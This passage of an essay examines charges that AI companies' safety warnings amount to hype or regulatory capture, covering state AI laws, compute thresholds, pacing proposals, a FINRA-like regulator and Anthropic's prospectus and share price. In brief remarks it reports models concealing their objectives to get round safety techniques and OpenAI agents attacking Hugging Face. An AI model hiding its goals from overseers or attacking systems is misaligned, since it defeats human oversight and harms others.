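| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Frontier companies, "entirely or disproportionately" | Risk assessment before training and internal use, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, blocking when safety lags behind capability |

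Amodei wrote that the threshold in SB 1047 was lower than the $500 million in SB 53 and that Anthropic objected to it. But SB 1047's threshold was based on training cost, while SB 53's is based on revenue. A new company with no sales and a $150 million training run would therefore have been subject to every duty in SB 1047 but only the lighter ones in SB 53. New York made a similar change to its RAISE Act, which the legislature first passed with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. The amended version uses $500 million in revenue.

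The Illinois law, SB 315, adds little to Amodei's case as he presents it. In June he listed it among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass, but he gave no threshold for it.

Exempting small firms may leave dangerous models unregulated. Gavin Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A legislator who accepted his argument would have to regulate smaller developers, which is what critics who allege regulatory capture warn about.

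### SB 53 and the word "completely"

For SB 1047, Amodei's description is accurate. A developer that spent less than the bill's thresholds on training or fine-tuning would have owed nothing.

SB 53 does not fully exempt small firms. The statute defines a "frontier developer" by computing power alone and a "large frontier developer" by computing power and revenue. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer even if it has no revenue. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report such a risk.

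SB 53 exempts smaller firms from its expensive requirements. Only large frontier developers have to write and publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks (including those from using models internally), and set up a channel for staff to raise concerns anonymously. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to these developers.

Few companies can fall between the two definitions, since they would have to spend perhaps $140 million on a single training run while having less than $500 million in sales. But some do exist in AI, where investors have put billions of dollars into laboratories that have no product. These companies are among Anthropic's most likely future rivals. Amodei should have said that SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties. His word "completely" is correct for an ordinary start-up, whose training runs use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

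Revenue under SB 53 includes that of affiliates, so a small AI team inside a giant company can't claim the exemption.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

David Sacks, who made the capture charge famous, objected to Anthropic's October draft more specifically than he had in his earlier attacks. His post of 17 October, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but said that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is a real concession because it leaves him and Amodei disagreeing over the numerical threshold for which companies the bill should cover.

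On 30 November Amodei wrote that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Sacks replied that Anthropic's own draft defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, while leading models now use about 10²⁷. He called 10²⁵ a stale figure that the European Union had invented three years earlier. California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks concluded the lower threshold would impose fixed costs on smaller firms and independent developers.

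Sacks is right about the gap. A federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also wants binding rules, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and covers only a handful of well-resourced developers. Anthropic hasn't shown why its own threshold should be ten times lower.

But who has to comply depends on more than the definition of a frontier model. Under the June proposal, a developer had to meet both a computing test and a size test. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt however large its model, unless it spent over $1 billion a year on research. If the October draft kept the size test, the low computing figure would do little harm to small firms. If Anthropic dropped the size test, Sacks's charge is correct and Amodei's statement is false.

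The secondary accounts don't settle whether the bill includes the size test. Baker Botts attributes the test to the June framework and doesn't say that the bill repeats it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in that framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That makes it more likely that the bill includes the test, but the spokesperson's summary doesn't confirm it.

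Sacks also worried about companies that adapt other people's models. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that takes his side, quotes him as saying that a start-up which fine-tunes an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular job. As "presumably" indicates, Sacks is making an inference, but it is a plausible one. SB 53 adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in a developer's later fine-tuning, and a lawyer could argue about whether someone else's training run counts. SB 1047 was clearer because it set a separate minimum for fine-tuning, which a federal bill could copy in one sentence.

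The draft's low computing threshold would also have displaced the higher ones in state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that the draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 through preemption, a federal law's power to set aside state laws on the same subject. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, then promised to revise that part. In a statement reprinted by the newsletter thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he answered criticisms of the draft on preemption, blocking, risk thresholds and recent incidents, but not on the computing threshold.

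### What compliance costs

In this example, a law costs each covered company $5 million a year in staff, audits and reports. The companies are invented, but the leader's revenue matches the annual rate of $65 billion that Kahn reported for Anthropic in August 2026. The last column shows the same calculation for a law that costs ten times as much.

| Company | Annual revenue | $5 million a year | $50 million a year |
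|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, if covered | $20 million | 25% | 250% |
| Start-up, if exempt | $20 million | 0% | 0% |
| Challenger | $500 million | 1% | 10% |
| Leader | $65 billion | Under 0.01% | Under 0.1% |

The law would raise rivals' costs if it applied to every firm. An exemption means start-ups pay nothing to comply, so the critics' main prediction, that compliance will put young companies out of business, is wrong for this law.

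The challenger's case depends on how much compliance costs. One per cent of revenue is a nuisance, but it won't drive out a company that already spends far more than that on chips. A leader hoping to get rid of a competitor would need the cost to be higher, perhaps ten per cent, which could put off investors.

Anthropic's payments to Accenture for evaluation provide some evidence about which column is closer. They come to $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That is about 0.3 per cent of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but it would be 40 per cent for the challenger. A smaller company would need fewer evaluators, so its fee should be lower, but the law would have to make that clear. Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as his model for embedded evaluators, offers a solution, because the federal supervisor of national banks charges fees that rise with a bank's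 assets.

Companies already at the frontier also have an advantage over one that has just outgrown the exemption. As thezvi observes, the major laboratories test their models before release anyway, and outside testing has become normal too.

Under the October draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. If he is right, compliance would be cheap for everyone and would keep out hardly any firms. Critics who think the industry writes soft rules for itself would then have a much stronger case than those who fear a barrier to entry.

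### Where an exemption doesn't help

Companies just above the revenue threshold have the clearest complaint, because their duties increase abruptly. Under SB 53, a company with $499 million in revenue has only the lighter duties, while one with $501 million has all of them. A growing firm might delay a sale to stay below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. If compliance cost 1 per cent of revenue, this would rarely be worth the trouble. Legislators could also phase in the duties.

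Anthropic's June proposal would create a problem for open-weight developers that has little to do with cost, because it would let a government agency pull a model after release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights from the thousands of people who have copied them. Any decision to block an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication. Small developers below the threshold are exempt, but the most capable open models come from large developers. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks, and he supports testing them as they approach the frontier. He hasn't said what would happen if an open model passed its tests and later turned out to be dangerous.

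Start-ups that build on another company's model are exempt as developers, but they can still lose access to that model if the government blocks it. CNA reports that in June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. This disrupted companies whose products ran on those models, whatever their revenue. A legal power to block models would make such interruptions more predictable, and might make them more common. Start-ups that fine-tune open models would also be affected if large developers decided that publishing them had become too risky.

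Some also fear that legislators will later lower the threshold. So far the state thresholds have moved up, from $100 million in training costs to $500 million in revenue. Anthropic has gone against that trend, at least on computing power, by moving from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

As chips improve and training runs grow, a fixed computing threshold that once covered only the leading companies comes to cover ordinary ones too. This happened with the European threshold of 10²⁵, which lends some support to Sacks's "eventually". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends covering large developers instead of particular models, partly because computing thresholds go out of date quickly and regulators may struggle to update them. It notes that American law already treats insurers and financial firms this way. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper shortly before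 he joined the Trump administration's science office, so regulating by company size has support well beyond Anthropic.

A small-firm exemption based on revenue or research spending is less likely to become outdated, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue isn't small, whatever chips cost.

Anthropic, though, wants to review its proposed criteria at least once a year and eventually replace computing thresholds with capability ones, because it expects dangerous models to need less and less computing power. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent disasters, but it means the rules could one day cover a small company with an efficient model, as Altman's threshold would. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "more aggressive regulatory measures" might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon. Anyone who takes the warnings seriously should expect a promise to exempt small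 developers to weaken as the technology gets cheaper. Keeping a size test alongside the capability test would preserve the promise but leave some dangerous models outside the rules.

### Pacing and the charge of a cartel

Exempting small firms addresses the fear that rules will hurt start-ups, but it doesn't address critics' concern that Amodei's plan for pacing amounts to collusion among the big companies.

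His September 2026 essay proposed that industry and democratic governments jointly control how fast AI advances. He preferred regulation because it would bind companies unwilling to cooperate. He also asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law, which prohibits anticompetitive agreements, for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The more detailed November principles would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to build later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period the agency in charge could extend. The agency would also set capability thresholds and block training or deployment when a company's safety measures fell short.

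The American Conservative calls this a cartel and compares it with two earlier ones. During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations to keep prices high, and his plan became a basis for the National Recovery Administration. American railways lobbied for a rule requiring every company to publish its rates, so that none could secretly undercut the others. According to the magazine, Amodei wants to verify that companies keep their safety commitments for the same reason.

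The Swope comparison is better than it first looks, because his plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, a cutoff the magazine calls the "frontier" threshold of its time. So a scheme can spare small firms and still let large ones fix prices. The exemption also didn't last, since the codes the National Recovery Administration approved bound small businesses too. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935 in a case about a Brooklyn poultry firm.

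The railway comparison is looser. Railways could see their competitors' prices in the published rates, while safety checks needn't reveal prices. The checks could still reveal how close a competitor is to its next model, which would help companies that wanted to coordinate. An antitrust waiver that let companies share test results and security methods, but not release dates or training plans, would remove much of that danger.

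Not every kind of pacing needs an antitrust waiver. Two companies that agree to delay their next models may violate antitrust law, because better models are the main thing they compete on. A statute that orders each of them to wait avoids this risk because it requires no agreement between them. Lawyers have noticed the risk of voluntary agreements. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) traced a new phase of the debate to Amodei's September essay.

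Sacks has said the leaders could slow down without Washington's help, Townhall reported. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Amodei argues, according to InfoCom, that even one company going back on its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk. That is a reason to prefer a law, whether a company is sincere or wants its competitors slowed.

Amodei's defence of pacing is that it harms the leaders "while not constraining those who are catching up", including open-weight developers.

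If a rule delays the leading company by three months with each new generation of models, a six-month lead over an exempt follower disappears after two generations. Up to this point Amodei is right, since a cartel would not normally give away its members' advantage. But once the follower catches up, the rule applies to it too, so it can't easily overtake. Pacing therefore takes away the leader's lead but gives it some protection from being displaced. A company's view of that trade depends on its position, and a company in second place ought to like it very much.

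That is why critics care whether Anthropic is ahead. One post that Hot Air reprints says Anthropic wants competitors to wait until it catches up. OhmyNews notes that the November essay followed the release of Google's Gemini 4, which some reviewers rated above Claude in coding and other tasks. The timing gives the charge some support for the November essay but not for the first, because Amodei called for pacing more than two weeks before Google announced Gemini 4 at the end of September.

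The American Conservative also suggests a financial motive. It argues that frontier companies lose money because they have to outspend one another, and that a slower race would let them cut back without fear of being overtaken. This fits OpenAI, whose losses the magazine says are growing, better than it fits Anthropic. According to Kahn's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic had positive adjusted operating income in its latest completed quarter, on more than $11.5 billion of revenue. OhmyNews reports that Anthropic's listing documents show over $100 billion in debts for computing and data centres. A company saves less by slowing down if it has to pay for its computers whether or not it trains on them.

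Chinese developers complicate the argument for both sides. Hot Air points out that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories, while Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models nearly every month, some of them up to 30 times cheaper to use. A cartel that leaves out its cheapest competitors will struggle to keep prices up. Hot Air answers that the next step will be to push non-Western models out of the market, but it cites no text to support this.

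Amodei does want to hold Chinese developers back by other means. According to InfoCom, he would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and act against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. He says these controls would preserve America's lead and so give its companies room to be careful. But they qualify his claim that pacing helps those who are catching up, because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. The developers it has most visibly helped include some of Anthropic's lowest-priced competitors.

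The waiting period does better on the raising-rivals'-costs test. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days voluntarily, so a legal minimum of 60 days would add to its own burden. A company that wanted to burden only its competitors would more likely have asked for 14.

Some safety advocates think the plan is too gentle. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear "safety-washing or regulatory capture", meaning that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. They use "regulatory capture", Sacks's phrase, for nearly the opposite complaint. If they are right that pacing would barely slow anyone, the leaders would sacrifice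 little and gain little as a supposed cartel.

### A regulator like FINRA, or "a DMV for AI"

Amodei has endorsed Demis Hassabis's idea of having a body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, run the tests. The appeal is that a private body of this kind can pay specialists more than a government department does and can change its tests without waiting for Congress.

Sacks rejected the comparison on the *All-In* podcast. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports him saying that the body wouldn't regulate itself at all. He called the "self" in "self-regulatory organisation" "a total fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He described this agency as a "DMV for AI" and predicted long queues and "pure regulatory capture".

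A rule that delays new models does not necessarily favour large companies. A fixed compliance cost weighs most on small companies, but a delay costs each company roughly in proportion to its size. If a new model would add 20 per cent to a company's annual revenue, a 90-day delay would cost a leader with $65 billion in revenue about $3.2 billion and a challenger with $500 million about $25 million. Each would lose about 5 per cent of a year's revenue, while exempt companies would lose nothing. Long delays would therefore be a poor way for Anthropic to increase its profits. They could still hurt challengers more if only the leaders had reserves, or if well-connected companies faced shorter waits.

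In his reply to Sacks in *Fortune*, Kahn cited the number of restaurants in San Francisco and repeated a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop there has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn thought California's new law had made this less true. He admitted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow and have more lobbying power, but he thought the public was still better off with food safety, labour and product liability rules. He made the same argument about the car industry, whose concentration he attributed mainly to causes other than regulation.

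The sandwich comparison doesn't answer Sacks's worry about speed, because sandwiches aren't inspected before they go on sale. A closer comparison is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and which Amodei proposed in a June essay as a model for AI regulation. Sacks replied that such agencies take years to approve anything. Amodei partly agrees, since in the same essay he complained that drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline and warned that AI-designed medicines would overload it. He wants faster approval for what AI produces but stricter approval for AI itself. These views are consistent if frontier models are the greater danger, but he still needs to explain to critics why his new agency wouldn't become just as slow. One partial answer would be a legal deadline for each test, after which the company could release its model unless the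 agency went to court.

Critics can point to FINRA's membership, which has fallen from about 5,000 firms when it began in 2007 to fewer than 3,500 today. The financial crisis and many years of mergers explain part of the fall, and small brokers blame compliance costs for some of it. The larger difference is that FINRA answers to thousands of firms that want different things, whereas an AI version would begin with perhaps six. George Stigler would have expected such a small group, with so much at stake, to organise easily. The independent board majority in Hassabis's design is therefore essential.

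Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. Those rules don't delay releases, so they don't answer Sacks's point. China also requires companies to pass a security assessment and register public chatbots before launch. That requirement is better evidence because it shows that a country can make companies wait for permission and still produce models close to the best American ones, though Chinese officials check for political content at least as much as for danger.

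## The claim that they would rather not say it, and whether warnings pay

The executives also say they take no pleasure in their warnings and give them because silence would be worse. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Dario Amodei said an AI company that kept quiet could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and didn't talk about them. When the interviewer raised the complaint that Anthropic's caution is "safety theater", he answered that people can already verify some of what he says and that the rest depends on the future.

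He had faced the same complaint that May, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He said the people building AI have a duty to be honest about what is coming. He found it strange that critics dismissed AI companies' warnings as hype, and he thought they should ask what would happen if the companies were right. In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei wrote that he gives these warnings so that governments and businesses have the best chance to adapt, and denied trying to be a "prophet of doom".

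Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that AI could go "quite wrong" and that OpenAI wanted to be vocal about it. In September 2026 an interviewer asked him about a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone. He said he didn't know how anyone could arrive at such a number, but that companies couldn't let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way of preventing that outcome (The Indian Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026). Jack Clark wrote in his October 2025 essay that he had come to his view of AI "uneasily", as a former journalist inclined to scepticism.

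Demis Hassabis has expressed a different regret, about the commercial race. He told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory longer and been used for more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. That isn't evidence either way about whether he dislikes giving warnings.

In these remarks, executives claim that speaking about the risks is unpleasant, that it harms the business, and that silence would be wrong. Nobody can check whether an executive finds it unpleasant, and it hardly matters, since he could hate doing it and still profit from it.

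Executives who say it would be wrong to stay silent about the risks are making a moral claim, which can be true even if the warnings are profitable. A doctor who owns shares in a vaccine company should still tell you about an epidemic. But a duty to warn applies in front of investors as well as journalists, and when the warning is inconvenient, so we can at least check whether executives warn consistently.

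Market data can test only the claim that the warnings harm the business. If they do, the executives really are speaking against their own interest, but if the warnings are profitable, they are closer to advertising.

### What the cigarette comparison assumes

Amodei's comparison assumes that silence is the profitable choice, as it was for the tobacco companies for decades. In 1954 they said in a joint advertisement that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 American states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits.

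A tobacco company that admitted cigarettes cause cancer could only lose customers, because the danger is not what smokers enjoy about them. An AI company that admits its model is good at finding software flaws may gain some, because defenders as well as attackers want that ability.

After Congress required warning labels on cigarette packets, tobacco companies argued that the labels protected them in court. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) the Supreme Court partly agreed, ruling that federal labelling law blocked some claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers. An AI company that has talked about danger for years could similarly tell a jury that its customers knew the risks. The claimant's lawyer would reply that the company knew them too and sold the product anyway. Warnings could therefore reduce or increase a company's liability, depending on the case.

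### How warnings could pay, and what they could cost

The last of Alexander's three arguments against the charges of hype, capture and distraction is that such corporate plots "would be incredibly dumb".

This argument rests on the assumption that people who have built some of the world's most valuable companies are too competent to choose a sales pitch that frightens voters and attracts regulators. But clever people do run bad campaigns. A pitch that hurts the industry may also suit one company, because that company gets the new customers while the public's hostility falls on the whole industry. Whether the plot would be dumb depends on whether the company would gain more than it lost.

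The gains from warnings include press attention and easier recruitment. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued in September 2026 that existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and had helped set the company's products apart.

Governments might also prefer to buy a dangerous technology from the company that takes the danger most seriously. Anthropic's experience in Washington gives this idea little support. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company wouldn't allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in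 August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. However, Anthropic lost this business by refusing the government's terms, and might have kept it if the company had only issued warnings.

Warning about AI's risks could turn voters hostile, bring stricter regulation and lawsuits, and make investors nervous. Anthropic named several of these risks in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It told investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that it also named disagreement with its political and social positions as a business risk. A company that used its opinions as advertising would still have to disclose that risk, so the disclosure shows only that Anthropic's lawyers thought it possible that the opinions would drive customers away.

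Investors may worry less about extinction than about smaller disasters. Before Anthropic filed its S-1, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives part of the answer: the company's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

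Suppose a share is worth $100 if nothing goes wrong. A 10 per cent chance that a lawsuit will bankrupt the company lowers its value to about $90, because the investor could have kept his money by buying something else. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction needn't lower the share's value relative to other investments, because they would all be worthless too. A purely selfish investor can therefore hear that AI might kill everyone and still pay full price, although he should worry about the regulation and public anger the warning may provoke. So a steady share price wouldn't show that investors disbelieve the warning.

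### Sales and valuations

If danger impresses buyers, sales should rise after alarming news. Anthropic's revenue figures give some support to both sides. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47 per cent on the second, and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. That implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for general release.

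Anthropic's growth then slowed in a quarter with more frightening news. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for pacing. thezvi attributes the slowdown to the products, because users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A critic could reply that the summer's alarming news was mostly about OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reportedly told investors in October that its growth had accelerated after it launched Astra (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). But Astra was also a better model than its predecessor, which gives customers a good reason to pay for it whether or not it scares them.

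The same difficulty applies to valuations. In July 2025 Amodei said Anthropic was worth $60 billion. By 1 June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, a funding round had reportedly valued it at about $965 billion, or 16 times as much (Particle.news, *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO*). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, based on the 1,300 per cent increase given in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

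The dates don't match exactly, and investors pay more for future sales than for past ones. Still, revenue growth accounts for nearly all of the increase. Fear could have contributed much only if it raised sales. Israel National News names Claude Code, a tool that helps programmers write software, as a key reason for the growth.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. The table shows the funding round before it and investors' valuations of the company after it. The figures from 18 November onwards include shares that employees and others may still receive, and the last figure is estimated from the share price.

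| Date in 2026 | Approximate value | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 June | $965 billion | Private funding round |
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion | Prospective buyers gave their first estimates |
| Later in October | $1.4 to $1.5 trillion | Anthropic briefed them on its finances |
| After 5 November | $1.2 to $1.3 trillion | The Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 per cent in a day |
| 18 November | $1.5 trillion | Anthropic set its price at $83 a share |
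| 19 November | $1.8 trillion | Shares closed their first day at $97.17 |
| 24 November | $1.5 trillion | Shares fell below $83 |
| 3 December | $2.2 trillion | Shares reached a record $122.18 |

The company's value roughly doubled between the funding round and early October, and a critic can point out that Amodei's essay came out in that period. But quarterly revenue also rose by about half, and the estimates of the company's value then fell by more than a third although Amodei hadn't withdrawn anything. The Paypers links the two reductions to the financial briefing and the fall in the index. thezvi reports that prediction-market traders marked the company down by about 4 per cent when it announced its third-quarter revenue, which suggests they were watching sales closely.

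The timing of the September essay partly fits the hype charge, because Amodei's warnings grew louder between the draft prospectus and the largest share sale in history. But they also grew louder within two months of the Hugging Face attack, which he gave as a reason. A competitor's agents carried out that attack, and his company had no control over when it happened.

### What Anthropic told investors

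In the prospectus it made public on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. According to Nolan, Anthropic also said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions. Nolan also reports its warning that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

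Other passages concern Anthropic's use of Claude to build later versions of Claude. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company conceded that a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect, and that new models could arrive too fast to evaluate properly. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

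Journalists were struck by the length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing. It has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It fills 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's fills 38 pages in a document of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

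These numbers are weak evidence of sincerity, because American law requires a company to tell buyers of its shares about significant risks. If it leaves one out and the shares fall, shareholders can sue, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. Mills's figures support him. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't known for warning of catastrophe, wrote about 50,400 words on its risks.

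Such a warning is weak evidence of sincerity. If 99 per cent of sincere companies and 97 per cent of insincere ones would include it, a reader who began 50 per cent confident that a company was sincere would, by the odds formula, end at 50.5 per cent.

The prospectus is more useful as a check on consistency. If executives believed that danger attracted investors, they would presumably stress it in the parts that the law lets them write as they choose. The founders' letter does connect danger with power, in the remark that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is close to what the hype charge predicts. But the letter also presents Anthropic as founded to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and Mint reports that those benefits include faster cures for diseases and higher productivity.

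thezvi, reading the filing as someone who thinks the danger is very great, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Mills called the same document's risk factors the wildest in history. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies and thezvi was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

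If thezvi is right, the filing is evidence against the hype charge, because Anthropic gave potential investors a milder warning than Amodei gave in his essays. It also makes Amodei's claim of a duty to warn less convincing, since investors had as much right to a plain statement as readers of the essays. Lawyers may have chosen the filing's tone, though. The essays were also public, so Anthropic did not hide the stronger warnings from investors.

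Anthropic also told investors it wouldn't carry out most of the pacing plan alone. As thezvi reads the filing, the company would let in embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only with the rest of the industry. It said it expected to lose to competitors if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Investors who read this had little reason to think the September essay would reduce their profits, so the high price they paid in November doesn't show that they approved of slowing down.

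### The listing and the market around it

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it charge $83. Including a private sale of $26 billion in shares to other companies, it raised about $107 billion. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, rose briefly to about $115 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. The $2 trillion valuation in many headlines was that day's peak.

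*ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* (Ali, 2026) reports that the shares then fell to close at $81.91 on 24 November, the fourth day of trading. The next day they touched $73.85. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that a six-session rally then took them to the record of 3 December. Amodei's message was the same on 25 November as on the first day of trading, yet a critic would conclude from the opening price that warnings pay and from the later price that they don't.

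The early fall was fairly ordinary. Facebook's shares dropped below their offer price on the second day in 2012, and Uber's did so on the first. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), which carries a CBS News report, cites a study of 32 of the biggest listings. Most of those companies had never warned that their product might end the world, yet the study found that more than half lost at least 50 per cent of their share price at some point in the first year.

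Analysts gave financial reasons for the fall. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions stretched valuations, the cost of data centres, rising interest rates and competition from cheaper open-weight models. Nvidia's shares fell 5.86 per cent on 24 November, according to Ali, so investors weren't singling out Anthropic.

Other technology shares had been weak for weeks, and by the day of the listing the Nasdaq index had lost more than 11 per cent since early October. CBS attributed the swings in AI shares to companies' borrowing for data centres, Jensen Huang's sudden exit from Nvidia, and fear that Democrats would crack down on AI after the midterm elections.

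That last fear describes the most plausible way warnings could have cost shareholders money. If executives' warnings turned voters against AI, and investors expected lawmakers to restrict it in response, the warnings lowered the value of every AI company, including those whose executives had given no warnings. How much they lowered it depends on whether Amodei is right that executives aren't the main cause of the public's dislike of AI.

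He now has a large personal stake in the answer. He and his six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, a holding worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million in connection with the listing. If the seven founders have equal stakes, each sale was only about 1 per cent of the seller's holding, so the sales are little evidence that the Amodeis expect the price to collapse.

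Altman, by contrast, ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, in an interview published on the same day as Amodei's first pacing essay. He said there was a lot to do on safety and called this an "ill-advised moment" for a listing (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). If danger attracted investors, a month of headlines about extinction would have been a good time to sell shares.

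Altman probably gave up less than this suggests. Safety was an honourable reason to give for the timing of the listing, but OpenAI may already have chosen the date for business reasons. Its finance chief had reportedly told staff in August that the company would likely go public in 2027, although she left open an earlier date. OpenAI could also raise money privately, and The Paypers reports that in October it was moving quickly to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing.

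Anthropic went ahead with its listing in the same climate, and it was the largest on record. Its success shows that a company can warn the public about its risks and still find buyers. It can't show that the warnings raised the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company, with the same revenue, if Amodei had kept quiet.

### How to measure the effect

Economists usually approach such a problem with an event study, which compares a share's movement after a piece of news with the movement they would otherwise have expected:

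abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and α is its average daily drift. Researchers estimate both from several months of earlier trading.

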